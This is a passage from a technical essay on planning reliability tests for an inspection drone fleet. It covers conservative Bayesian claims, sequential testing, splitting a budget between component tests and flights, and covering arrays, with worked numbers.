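Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only a partial belief. The calculation then uses whichever full set of beliefs is consistent with that partial belief and least favourable to the claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) deals with this kind of reasoning for an expert who makes a claim without being certain of it. For the drone, the reasoning could go as follows.

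1. The engineers are 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the least favourable case, all of this 80% belongs to a rate of exactly 0.1%, since a lower rate would explain a run of successes better.
2. The other 20% belongs to a rate just above 1%, which breaks the requirement but has the best chance of going unnoticed.
3. After n runs without failure, the probability that the drone meets its 1% requirement is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

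This reaches 95% after 173 runs. If the engineers were 90% sure at the start, they would need 83 runs. If they were only 50% sure, they would need 326, which is more than the plain failure-free test, so a weak belief handled this cautiously saves nothing. (The two methods don't claim quite the same thing, because only the Bayesian result is a probability that this drone is good.)

A lot depends on whether the engineers' 80% or 90% is justified. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and an observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that its next use will succeed as (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore justify 90%, but only if the new product is similar to the old ones and someone has established that each of the eight achieved 0.1%. For software, nobody has a convincing measure of similarity.

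Prior evidence doesn't make ultra-high reliability requirements testable. Suppose the requirement is one failure per billion hours and the test lasts 10,000 hours. By the calculation above, a test without failures improves the odds in favour of the claim by a factor of at most 1.00001, so nearly all the final confidence was there before the test. A single failure can also eliminate the prior confidence. Someone who is "80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%" might, in the least favourable case, put the whole 80% on a rate of exactly zero, which one failure refutes. Engineers can avoid this only by committing to a more detailed belief. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that some conservative results are very pessimistic and proposes ways to make them less so, but argues that others are a useful warning against looser reasoning.

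### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the owner plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs, where one failure is acceptable. A drone with a 1% failure rate then has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the owner is willing to extend the test again, to 628 runs with two failures allowed, the pass rate rises to 9.3%, and further extensions raise it more. Checking the results every evening and stopping on the first good day also raises the pass rate.

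A sequential test is designed to let testers check the results as they come in. A simple one, based on Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, compares the hypothesis that the drone is good (failure rate 0.2%) with the hypothesis that it is bad (1%). The tester keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results if the drone is good to their probability if it is bad. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure divides it by 5. The drone passes when the ratio reaches 20.

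For a bad drone, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after each run equals its value before. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So a bad drone passes at most 5% of the time, however often the tester checks the ratio. The owner can also give up at any point, since giving up never passes a bad drone.

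In the sequential test, the drone passes after 373 runs without a failure, 574 with one or 775 with two. An owner who keeps testing a good drone until it passes would need about 620 runs on average. A fixed plan needs about 1,050 runs to pass the same drone 98% of the time. The saving is smaller if the owner would accept a lower chance of passing it, and if no run fails, the sequential test takes 74 more runs than the failure-free plan.

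### After a fault has been fixed

If the drone fails on run 250 and the engineers correct the fault, the strict rule is to restart the count from zero, because the corrected drone is a new system. Another 49 good runs would show only that the new system's failure rate is below 5.9%. They cannot be added to the earlier 250 to claim "299 runs without a known fault".

Littlewood and Strigini argue for starting the tests again after a fix, even though a fix usually makes software better, because it can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the corrected program for a long time. The case for starting again is probably even stronger when the fix is to retrain a learned model, since retraining can change its outputs for images unrelated to the failure.

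Reliability growth models are meant to avoid the restart by extrapolating from the times between successive failures. They can work for modest targets, but debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 time units, while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first six bugs. To reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

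### When more tests cost more than they are worth

A regulator or customer may insist on 95% confidence. An owner who only has to decide whether to release the drones can also stop when further tests would cost more than they are worth. Further tests have value only if their results could change the decision.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the drones are bad (1% failures) and a 90% chance that they are good (0.2%). Releasing bad drones would cost an extra $160,000 in damage, and a redesign that makes them good costs $60,000. Releasing now has an expected cost of 10% × $160,000 = $16,000, which is less than the cost of the redesign. The owner would prefer the redesign only if the chance that the drones are bad rose above 60/160 = 37.5%.

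Even a perfect test would save only $100,000, and only in the 10% of cases where the drones are bad, so no test is worth more than $10,000. A real batch of 100 runs is worth less. Two or more failures would raise the chance that the drones are bad above 37.5%. Bad drones would produce such a result 26.4% of the time, and good drones 1.7% of the time. The batch is therefore worth

0.1 × 26.4% × $100,000 − 0.9 × 1.7% × $60,000 ≈ $1,700

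At $10 a run the owner should buy it, and at $50 a run the owner should stop and release.

Owners should do this calculation for batches of several sizes before they stop testing, not just for one run at a time. If the next run failed, the chance that the drones are bad would rise only to 35.7%, which isn't enough to change the decision. The next run alone is therefore worth nothing, even though the next hundred are worth $1,700.

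### Counting exposure for a fleet

Twelve drones flying together for an hour log twelve drone-hours. Treating those hours as independent is reasonable for faults such as a worn motor bearing, which affect each drone separately. But the drones share the weather, software, scheduler and radio link. If every pair of drones has the same correlation ρ between their failures, a common rule of thumb for the number of independent hours is 12 / (1 + 11ρ).

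| Correlation between drones (ρ) | Independent hours in one hour of flight by twelve drones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation removes half of the apparent evidence. Failures are too rare to give a good estimate of the correlation ρ, so the owner may have to estimate it from more frequent events, such as late detections, and should assume a high value when in doubt.

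For failures of the fleet as a whole, an hour of flight counts as only one fleet-hour. Flying smaller groups for longer can't make up the difference, because interactions depend on how many drones can meet. Twelve drones flying for one hour and four drones flying for three hours both log twelve drone-hours, but the twelve form 66 pairs and log 66 pair-hours, while the four form 6 pairs and log only 18. Four drones also never produce a queue of twelve requests.

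It is often better to count the events that could trigger the failure. Suppose that in one day-long trial the scheduler hands over 400 blocks of airspace and the radio link goes down once, all without a failure. If the hand-overs are independent, they show that fewer than 0.75% of hand-overs fail. The single outage shows only that fewer than 95% of outages cause a failure. The San Francisco blackout also counts as one event, no matter how many dark signals Waymo's cars crossed that evening.

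For the requirement on the whole inspection, each test is one whole inspection. The owner may be able to afford only ten, and ten without a failure show only that the fleet fails in fewer than 26% of inspections.

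## Dividing the budget between levels

Ten failure-free trials of the whole fleet support only a weak claim. The same money would pay for many flights by one drone, or for a huge number of detector runs. The interaction probability, q, determines how far those cheaper tests can support a claim about the whole fleet.

### When only the parts can fail

Consider a drone with two components, a detector and a brake controller, both of which must work on every flight. The detector works with probability R₁ and the brake controller with probability R₂. If they fail independently and nothing else can go wrong, the drone's reliability is R₁R₂.

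Suppose testers run each of the drone's two components n times without a failure. The probability of this result is R₁ⁿ × R₂ⁿ = (R₁R₂)ⁿ, which is also the probability that the complete drone makes n flights without a failure. The component tests therefore support the same claim about the drone's reliability as the flights do. If one component has had fewer tests than the other, only the smaller number counts, because all the unreliability could lie in the component with fewer tests.

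The owner should compare the price of one flight with the price of testing every component once. If a flight costs 10 units and a component test costs 1, testing both components of a two-component system costs 2 units and replaces a flight at a fifth of the price. The saving shrinks as the number of components grows, and with ten components, a full set of tests costs as much as a flight.

Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, review methods used mainly at Los Alamos National Laboratory and give a similar rule for pass-or-fail tests. If a system test costs at least as much as one test of each component, they recommend buying only component tests. This holds even when the prices are equal, because a failed flight may not show which component was to blame, while a failed component test does. If a system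 test costs the same as a test of a single component, they recommend buying only system tests. For a system test that is cheaper than the pair they expect a mixture, but they have not worked out which one. (Equal prices are a case of this, so the last two statements overlap.)

Component tests can support much stronger claims about parts that back each other up. Suppose the drone has two detectors and needs only one of them, and each passes 300 tests. If the detectors fail independently, these results show with 95% confidence that both fail together less than 0.0025% of the time. Without assuming independence, the same results show only that this happens less than 0.5% of the time, a limit 200 times as high. Sixty failure-free flights would show only that the joint failure rate is below 4.9%.

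### An example with 600 units of money

If the drone can also fail through an interaction, with probability q, its reliability is R₁R₂(1 − q). The owner has 600 units to spend. A component test costs 1 unit and a flight costs 10. The table gives the reliability that each split of the budget supports with 95% confidence if no test fails.

| Split of the 600 units | q is zero | q is at most 1% | q is unknown |
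|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tests of each component | 99.0% | 98.0% | Nothing |
| 150 tests of each component, 30 flights | 98.3% | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| 60 flights | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

When q is unknown, the 600 component tests support no claim about the assembled drone, because they could all pass even if the drone failed every time. In the half-and-half split, only the 30 flights count, because in the worst case the components are perfect and interactions cause every failure. Sixty flights support the same claim in every column, because each flight tests the components and their interaction together.

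An owner who wrongly assumes that q is zero can make a false claim. Suppose the components are perfect but q is 2%. Every component test passes, and the owner claims a reliability of at least 99.0% for a drone whose true reliability is 98%. Sixty flights of the same drone would have a 70% chance of including at least one failure.

The last column is a worst-case bound, and the owner may know enough about q to rule out the worst case. If an analysis of the contracts between the parts shows that q cannot exceed 1%, the component tests are again the best choice. Spending the whole budget on component tests and spending it all on flights support equally strong claims when the limit on q is 3.9%. If the owner can justify a lower limit, component tests alone support the strongest claim, and otherwise flights alone do. With a fixed limit on q, a mixture is never better than both extremes.

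### Evidence from earlier versions

Engineers are more likely to have flown an earlier version of the drone than to have a fixed limit on q. Suppose they judge that those flights count as 100 failure-free observations of the interaction, which is a simple kind of prior belief about q. Each new test of both components adds one observation of the components, and each new flight adds one of the components and one of the interaction. The smaller of the two totals determines the claim.

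| Tests of each component | Flights | Observations of the parts | Observations of the interaction | Reliability supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 97.0% |
| 150 | 30 | 180 | 130 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 40 | 140 | 140 | 97.9% |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 160 | 95.1% |

The best split is now to test each component 100 times, to match what is already known about the interaction, and spend the rest on flights. This also limits the damage if the engineers have overrated the old flights. Even if those flights are worthless as evidence, the 40 new ones support a reliability of 92.8%, whereas 300 tests of each component would support no reliability figure.

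In this calculation, the owner has reason to spend less on component tests if they become cheaper. At 0.01 units per test, 100 tests of each component cost only 2 units, and the owner can spend nearly all of the remaining budget on flights. More component tests would cost almost nothing, but they would not strengthen the claim.

In the example fleet, an inspection needs all twelve drones to work, so testing each part once takes twelve single-drone flights. Suppose a flight costs 10 units, a fleet trial costs 300 and the owner has 3,000. If the drones fail independently and q is zero at the fleet level, 300 single flights count as 25 inspections and support a reliability of 88.7% per inspection. Ten fleet trials support only 74.1%. If q is unknown but trials of an earlier fleet count as 15 new ones, the best split is 180 single flights and 4 fleet trials, which supports 85.4%.

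### Models that combine results from several levels

These calculations assume that no test fails. If some fail, or if existing data are uneven, testers need a model that combines the results from every level. Wilson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, in which a table gives the probability that the system works for each combination of working and failed components. In their example, a system with three components has a 0.9 probability of working when all three work, and 0.4 when only the first has failed.

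The 0.9 means that q is 10%. The 0.4 allows for component failures that don't make the system fail. If each component is 95% reliable and the rest of the table is as in the example, the system is 82.7% reliable. A plain chain, which fails if and only if a component fails, would be 85.7% reliable.

The owner of the example fleet already has estimates for such a table from the 40 paired runs. The drone succeeded in 90% of the runs in which every component passed, and in 40% of the others. Suppose a component fails on about 5% of flights. The drone's reliability is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5%. If more component tests showed that the 5% could be anything from 4% to 6%, the drone's reliability would lie between 87% and 88%. But the confidence interval for q ran from 2% to 27%, which puts the drone's reliability anywhere from 71% to 95%. More component tests would barely narrow that range.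 (As before, none of these figures is a rate in service.)

Before adding any data to such models, engineers should check what their prior beliefs about the components imply for the whole system. An engineer with no opinion about a component might assume that its reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which averages 50%. A chain of ten such components then has an average reliability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which few engineers would believe of their own product.

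In *A Fully Bayesian Approach for Combining Multilevel Failure Information in Fault Tree Quantification*, Hamada, Martz and Wilson also use top-level results to learn about the parts. This suits products already in service, which often have more records of the whole system than of its components.

### Simulating the results before paying for the tests

Given such a model, testers can estimate how useful a set of tests will be before running any. Wilson and colleagues measure usefulness by the credible interval for the system's reliability, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model, the prior beliefs and the data.

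1. Combine the existing data and prior beliefs into a distribution of plausible values for the reliability of each component and for the way the components combine.
2. Choose a candidate allocation, meaning a number of tests at each level that the budget covers.
3. Draw one set of values from the distribution and treat them as the truth. Simulate the results that the candidate tests would then give.
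4. Update the distribution with the simulated results and record the length of the 90% credible interval for the system's reliability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The allocation's score is the length that 90% of these intervals do not exceed.
6. Score other allocations and keep the one with the lowest score. A genetic algorithm does the search, so that nobody has to try them all.

They applied this to a system with two components that must both work. The existing data were 2 successful system tests, 5 successful tests of one component, and 10 tests of the other, 9 of them successful. The 90% credible interval for the system's reliability ran from 0.579 to 0.992, a length of 0.413. The budget was 2,500; each system test cost 30 and each component test cost 1.

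The model represented uncertainty about how the components combine as a factor that multiplies the system's odds of success. The factor's 90% credible interval was about 0.21 to 15.6. Even if both components were known to be 95% reliable, this uncertainty would leave the system's reliability between 66% and 99%.

The best allocation was 83 system tests, the most the budget allowed, with the last 10 units spent on one component. It shortened the interval from 0.413 to 0.160, even though each system test cost 30 times as much as a component test. When Wilson and colleagues assumed they knew exactly how the components combined, the best allocation at such prices spent the entire budget on component tests. They expect milder doubt about this to give a more even split, as it did in the drone calculation with 100 earlier observations.

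This is one small example that started with only two system tests, so the figure of 83 doesn't generalize. The multiplying factor is also an odd way to represent interaction failures, because it means that nearly perfect parts always make a nearly perfect system. If the components together are 99.9% reliable, a factor of 0.21 still leaves the system 99.5% reliable. But two drones can block each other however good their detectors are. With q at 10%, the same components would make a system only 89.9% reliable. Wilson and colleagues allow the factor to be replaced when engineers have a specific kind of failure in mind, and the fleet's owner should replace it with q.

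The search takes a lot of computing. Wilson and colleagues scored 2,000 allocations, and the final figure of 0.160 required 1,000 simulated data sets with 10,000 random draws for each. *Computationally efficient resource allocation for complex system reliability studies*, an Iowa State University thesis, starts from this problem. The owner can also spend the budget in stages. In *Resource Allocation*, Anderson-Cook describes collecting system and component data sequentially, so the results of one round of tests can guide the next. For example, if the first 20 flights go well, q becomes less uncertain, and component tests may then be a better use of the remaining money.

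### Tests for estimating reliability

A narrow interval is the right goal if the owner wants to know how reliable the drone is. The owner may need to divide the money differently to find and fix faults, or to decide whether to release the drone.

*Test plan allocation to minimize system reliability estimation variability* divides tests between components to minimise the variance of the system reliability estimate when only component tests are available. For two components in a chain with equal test prices, the number of tests of each should be proportional to √((1 − R) / R), where R is the component's reliability. A component that fails 10% of the time should get about 3.3 times as many tests as one that fails 1% of the time. A failure-free claim would need equal numbers of tests, so the best split depends on the aim even within one level.

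Many tests produce a measurement instead of a pass or a failure. For example, the distance the vehicle needs to stop from 20 m/s might be uncertain for three reasons. The reaction time contributes a standard deviation of 2.0 m, the braking 1.7 m, and errors in the stopping formula 1.5 m. If these are independent, the total is √(2.0² + 1.7² + 1.5²) = 3.0 m. Bench tests that halve the uncertainty about the reaction time reduce the total to 2.5 m, while brake tests that halve the uncertainty about braking reduce it to 2.6 m. Perfect knowledge of both would still leave the 1.5 m from the formula, which only real stops can reduce. This formula error plays the same role as q in pass-or-fail tests.

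Bayesian networks can do this calculation for large systems in which several components share uncertain quantities. *Test campaign design for model uncertainty reduction*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, uses such networks to compare whole test campaigns and choose the one likely to reduce uncertainty in the system's output most efficiently. Its examples include thermal vibration, a simplified telescope mirror and the growth of fatigue cracks.

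Some owners want good estimates for the parts as well as the whole, perhaps because they will reuse the detector in another product. *A Case Study on Selecting a Best Allocation of New Data* (Lu, Chapman and Anderson-Cook, 2013) uses Pareto fronts for this problem. An allocation is on the Pareto front if no other allocation is better on one goal without being worse on another. A talk by Anderson-Cook and Lu, *Strategic Future Data Collection for Complex Systems Based on Multiple Reliability Objectives*, describes how the decision-maker then chooses among these allocations according to the importance of each goal.

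In the 600-unit example with q unknown, suppose the owner cares about the claims for both the drone and its less-tested component. Testing one component 400 times and the other 200 times supports no claim for the drone and 98.5% for the less-tested component. Testing each 300 times also supports no claim for the drone but raises the component claim to 99.0%, so the owner can discard the uneven split. Spending half the budget on component tests and half on flights supports 90.5% for the drone and 98.3% for the component, while spending it all on 60 flights supports 95.1% for both. Neither of these last two options is better on both claims, so an owner who values the component claim highly could reasonably choose the half-and-half split, although it was a poor choice for the drone alone.

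### Tests for finding faults

When the aim is to improve the drone, a test is useful if it reveals a fault that engineers can fix and that would otherwise have caused failures. How much a fix helps depends heavily on the architecture. Suppose the drone has two detectors that back each other up and one brake controller, each 90% reliable, which makes the drone 89.1% reliable. Raising the brake controller to 95% raises the drone to 94.1%, but raising one detector to 95% raises it only to 89.6%.

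Eberhart, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Architecture-Guided Test Resource Allocation Via Logic*, built a tool called Astrahl that uses this kind of information. Its user supplies a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of component faults that make the system fail. The user also supplies a function for each component that describes how confidence in it grows with spending. Astrahl then searches for the split that gives the most confidence in the whole. (The paper's worked example describes two pairs of components that back each other up, but gives the formula for a different arrangement, so anyone who copies it should check the formula first.)

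In calculations on 200 random fault trees with six components each, Astrahl gave higher average confidence than an even split at every budget. It also beat a split that gave more money to the components in which confidence was lower. Eberhart and colleagues then simulated faults, giving each test a 10% chance of finding each fault in the component. Astrahl still did best, but by a smaller margin. Both experiments assume that components fail independently and that the fault tree is correct. Astrahl also divides money only among components, so it could not have allocated any to a flight.

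*Optimal Allocation of Resources in Reliability Growth* (Heydari, 2018) includes tests at higher levels. Heydari assumes that engineers fix faults as they find them, so that after τ hours of testing, a component's failure rate is λβτ^(β−1). λ sets the scale, and β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the rate falls with testing. With β = 0.7, halving the failure rate takes ten times as much testing. These diminishing returns favour spreading the money over several components.

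Heydari adds a "pseudo-component" for each subsystem and one for the whole system to represent failures that arise when components are connected. Only tests of the assembled subsystem or system can improve these pseudo-components. In the numerical example, an hour of testing an assembly also improves each component inside it as much as a tenth of an hour of testing that component alone. Testing costs 0.2 to 0.8 per hour for a component, 4 to 7 for a subsystem and 20 for the whole system.

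The algorithm found an allocation over all three levels with a system reliability of 0.966, and proved that no allocation could improve on this by more than about 0.0005. Reserving 10% of the budget for connections and optimising each share separately gave only 0.951. Heydari acknowledges that trying many different shares might work fairly well, but would take more computing time. The figures for the components and connections are invented, and the model treats them as known. If the real connections were worse, the best allocation would put more money into assembled tests.

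The exact algorithm may be unnecessary in practice. On 16 problems with component tests only, a simple random search called simulated annealing came within 0.0001 of the best reliability in under a second. The exact algorithm adds a guarantee of how close an answer is to the best one.

### Tests for a release decision

*Determining the Bayesian Optimal Sampling Strategy in a Hierarchical System*, a Sandia National Laboratories report (Boggs, Grace and colleagues, 2010), describes a method for choosing the tests that leave the lowest chance of a wrong verdict on whether a system meets its requirement. For each possible set of results, the method finds the verdict more likely to be right and the chance that it is still wrong. It then averages that chance over all the results the tests might give. A weighted cost term allows tests with different prices to be compared.

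Suppose the owner thinks there is a 70% chance that the fleet meets its requirement. Releasing it now would then have a 30% chance of being wrong. Another night of detector runs might change the 70% to 68% or 72%, but the owner would release the fleet either way, so the runs would not improve this decision. Suppose instead that a fleet trial would raise the 70% to 80% if it succeeded and lower it to 10% if it failed. These figures imply that the trial has an 86% chance of success. If the owner releases the fleet only after a success, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 30% to 0.86 × 20% + 0.14 × 10% = 18.6%.

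Boggs and colleagues apply their method only to tests at the lowest level of the system, although their notation would allow other kinds. They also treat wrongly releasing a system and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad, which few fleet owners would accept. They state in the abstract that they tested the algorithm on an example system, but in the conclusion they list a numerical demonstration as future work, and the report contains none. One printed form of the decision rule has its inequality reversed, so it would accept a system that is probably bad.

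### When to test mostly at the bottom

The framework of Lanus and colleagues recommends many tests at the lowest levels and few at the highest, while Wilson and colleagues spent almost their entire budget at the highest. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the framework's advice is about the number of tests and the 83-test result is about money. In the best split with 100 earlier observations, the owner runs 200 component tests and 40 flights, so flights take two-thirds of the money although they are only one-sixth of the tests.

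Testing mostly at the component level is right for an early design that still has many faults. Suppose the drone currently fails on 5% of flights. If the owner spends all 600 units on flights, the chance that all 60 succeed is 4.6%, so the owner almost certainly won't be able to claim a failure-free record. Now suppose the owner first spends 200 units on component tests, and the engineers fix enough of the faults found to bring the failure rate down to 1%. The remaining 400 units pay for 40 flights, and the chance that all 40 succeed is 67%. Forty failure-free flights support a reliability claim of only 92.8%, compared with 95.1% for 60, but the owner is far more likely to be able to make that claim. The component tests help by improving the drone, even if they add nothing to the worst-case bound.

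Flights before the last fix, and tests chosen to expose faults, do not count towards the claim. The owner should therefore spend on finding faults first, then freeze the design, and only then start the flights that support the claim. The money for those flights should be reserved at the outset, or the search for faults may use it up.

Testing mostly at the lowest level is also right, even for the final claim, when component tests are cheap and good evidence shows that q is small. Strict separation of the parts and long experience with a similar design can each provide some of that evidence. Without such evidence, component tests cannot support a claim about the whole, however many pass.

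### Learned components

None of the demonstrations by Wilson, Heydari, or Eberhart and their colleagues includes a learned component. Eberhart and colleagues mention machine learning as a case where confidence may take more effort to build, but they did not test their tool on a learned component. One of their suggested confidence functions assumes that each random test covers a known fraction of the possible inputs. Nobody knows what fraction of possible camera images a thousand test images cover, so the function would have little meaning for the drone's detector.

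The formula R₁R₂(1 − q) also assumes that R₁ is the same in the component test and in flight. In the earlier example with blurred images, the detector found 98.6% of cables in the developer's test set but only 96.0% on the drone. If the owner used 98.6% for R₁, the assembled drone would succeed only 0.96 / 0.986 = 0.974 times as often as predicted, as if q were 2.6%, even if the parts otherwise worked together perfectly. An owner who has not yet tested a learned detector on images recorded in flight therefore has reason to assume a larger q and to move money from detector runs to flights.

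## Choosing the test cases at each level

The owner has paid for 180 single-drone flights and 4 fleet trials, and someone has to decide which ones to run. The choice depends mainly on whether the owner wants to find failures or estimate how often they occur. It also depends on the level. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) calls for methods, metrics and test designs that suit each level. Four methods cover most needs.

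| Method | What it tells the tester | Where it suits the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial design | How much each condition changes a measurement | Perception or one drone, with a handful of conditions |
| Covering array | Whether some small combination of settings causes a failure | The scheduler, software interfaces, the simulated fleet |
| Adaptive search | Where the worst results lie | One drone or the fleet, in a simulator |
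| Random sampling from the operational profile | How often failures occur in use | The flights and fleet trials that support the final claim |

### Factorial designs

In a full factorial design, testers run every combination of the chosen settings. For a drone's approach to a cable, they might vary the light (day or dusk), the wind (calm or gusty) and the video recorder (off or on), which gives 2³ = 8 flights. In each flight, they measure how far from the cable the drone stops. Suppose it stops 4 m away, except in the two flights with both dusk and gusts, where it stops 2 m away. The average distance is 3.5 m whether the recorder is on or off, so the recorder makes no difference.

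To save money, the testers could fly only half the combinations, which is a fractional factorial design.

| Light | Wind | Recorder | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Calm | On | 4 m from the cable |
| Dusk | Calm | Off | 4 m |
| Day | Gusty | Off | 4 m |
| Dusk | Gusty | On | 2 m |

The average is now 3 m with the recorder on and 4 m with it off, so the recorder appears to reduce the average by 1 m. If the testers had flown the other four combinations instead, it would have appeared to increase the average by 1 m. In each half, the light and wind settings determine the recorder's setting, so nobody can separate the recorder's effect from the joint effect of light and wind. Statisticians call such effects confounded, or aliased.

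Larger designs confound fewer effects. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. A standard 16-run design confounds the effects of single factors with those of pairs. A 32-run design separates the effects of single factors from those of pairs, but still confounds some pairs with each other. Separating all the pairs takes 128 runs, and works only if combinations of three or more factors have no effect. Lanus and colleagues accept fractional designs when testers don't expect the confounded interactions to matter. That is often reasonable for the stopping distance of one drone, but harder to defend in a search for interaction failures, because the owner suspects that combinations do matter.

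Operators can be confounded with conditions too. If one operator handles every dusk flight and another every daylight flight, testers can't separate the effect of the operators' skill from the effect of the light. Testers can assign operators to conditions at random, or have each operator work in several conditions and compare the results.

### Covering arrays

Testers who only want to know whether some combination of settings makes the drone fail can use a covering array, which needs fewer runs than a factorial design. A factorial design balances the settings so that testers can compare averages, while a covering array only has to include every combination of settings for any *t* factors at least once. For seven factors with two settings each, JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, a guide to statistical software, compares a fractional factorial design of 8 runs with a covering array of 6.

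One drone's battery, position, lens and radio settings can combine in 81 ways, but nine flights cover every pair of settings. The arrangement below adapts a coded one from Grömping's *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (2026).

| Flight | Battery | Position | Lens | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Above the deck | Clean | Strong |
| 2 | Half | Beside | Dusty | Strong |
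| 3 | Low | Below | Wet | Strong |
| 4 | Full | Beside | Wet | Weak |
| 5 | Half | Below | Clean | Weak |
| 6 | Low | Above the deck | Dusty | Weak |
| 7 | Full | Below | Dusty | Lost |
| 8 | Half | Above the deck | Wet | Lost |
| 9 | Low | Beside | Clean | Lost |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of settings, but the flights include only a third of the possible triples. For example, the drone never flies below the deck with a low battery and no radio.

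Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but the smallest array that covers every pair of settings for any two factors has only 14 tests (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019, *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*). A tester's array may be larger, because the ready-made arrays in the main public library are sometimes well above the best known size, according to Grömping.

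The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors. The whole fleet has 48 factors, four on each of twelve drones. Testers can place them in a grid of five rows and ten columns. The first 11 tests use an 11-test array for five factors, with every factor in a row given the same setting. The next 14 use the 14-test array for ten factors, with every factor in a column given the same setting. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so these 25 tests cover every pair of settings, including "drone 4 has a wet lens while drone 5 has lost its radio". They would cost 7,500 units as real fleet trials, so the owner would run them in simulation.

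Covering larger combinations takes many more tests. If each factor has three settings, covering all triples takes at least 27 tests, and covering all combinations of four takes at least 81. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool covered them with 180. Covering all combinations of four may take about 20,000.

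A covering array does not show which settings caused a failure. Suppose only flight 9 fails, and the failure happens whenever its cause is present. No single setting can be the cause, because each also occurs in two flights that passed. The cause could be any of the six pairs of settings in flight 9, or a larger combination. The testers can repeat flight 9 four times, changing a different setting each time. If the drone still fails with another lens condition or position, but not with a fuller battery or a working radio, the cause is the low battery together with the lost radio.

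The guarantee also applies only to failures that happen every time. If a pair of settings causes a crash in 30% of flights, there is a 70% chance that the single flight containing it won't reveal the problem. To find it with 95% confidence, the testers would have to fly the array nine times, for a total of 81 flights. For the same money they could fly all 81 combinations once, which tests each pair nine times and also covers every triple.

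### How many factors real faults involve

Pairwise testing makes sense only if most faults can be triggered by one setting or a combination of two. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

| Software | How many conditions the failures needed |
|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | One or two in 97% of cases, at most four |
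| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | One or two in more than 70% of cases, at most six |
| NASA spacecraft planner | Tests of all pairs found over 80% of the flaws in its plan-finding, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces |

No failure in their data required a combination of more than six conditions to trigger it. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance.

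These data probably make faults look simpler than they are. Investigators could count the conditions in only 109 of 342 medical recalls, and a fault that needs many conditions is more likely to leave an unclear report. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff suggest in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well for real-time software and for faults that depend on the order of events. Both warnings apply to the scheduler. A late order to leave a block causes a collision only if another drone enters at the wrong moment, and a table of settings has no column for that timing unless testers add one.

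### Whether the rule holds for learned components

A plausible explanation for the rule in ordinary software is that a few input values can send a program down a faulty branch. A learned detector has no such branches. Blur, glare and distance each change its output a little, and it may miss a cable only when all three are moderately bad. Kuhn's data on conventional programs therefore can't show that testing pairs of conditions is enough for the detector.

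The evidence about average accuracy is more direct. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) altered the inputs of image and text classifiers in several ways at once. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three. If the alterations act independently, testers can predict accuracy on those 125 by multiplying the accuracies for each alteration alone. A model that is right on 90% of images with one alteration, 80% with another and 70% with the third should then be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three.

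Because alterations often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second model on results with one or two alterations and used it to predict results with three or four. Over five tasks, its aggregate error was below 7%, and it cut the number of classifier runs by 60–80%. Testers can therefore learn most of what they need to know about average accuracy from tests with one or two alterations. That helps an owner choose which conditions to study further, but an error of several percent is too large to support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of cables.

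What "all pairs" covers also depends on how testers define the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, points out that splitting one factor into two weakens the guarantee. Suppose images can suffer blur, glare or rain, radio links can suffer delay, loss or interference, and each problem can be slight, moderate or heavy. If testers treat image damage and radio trouble as two factors with nine settings each, covering all pairs takes 81 tests. If they treat kind and severity as separate factors, they have four factors with three settings each and need only nine tests. Both plans achieve full pairwise coverage, but the smaller one tests only nine of the 81 combinations of image damage and radio trouble.

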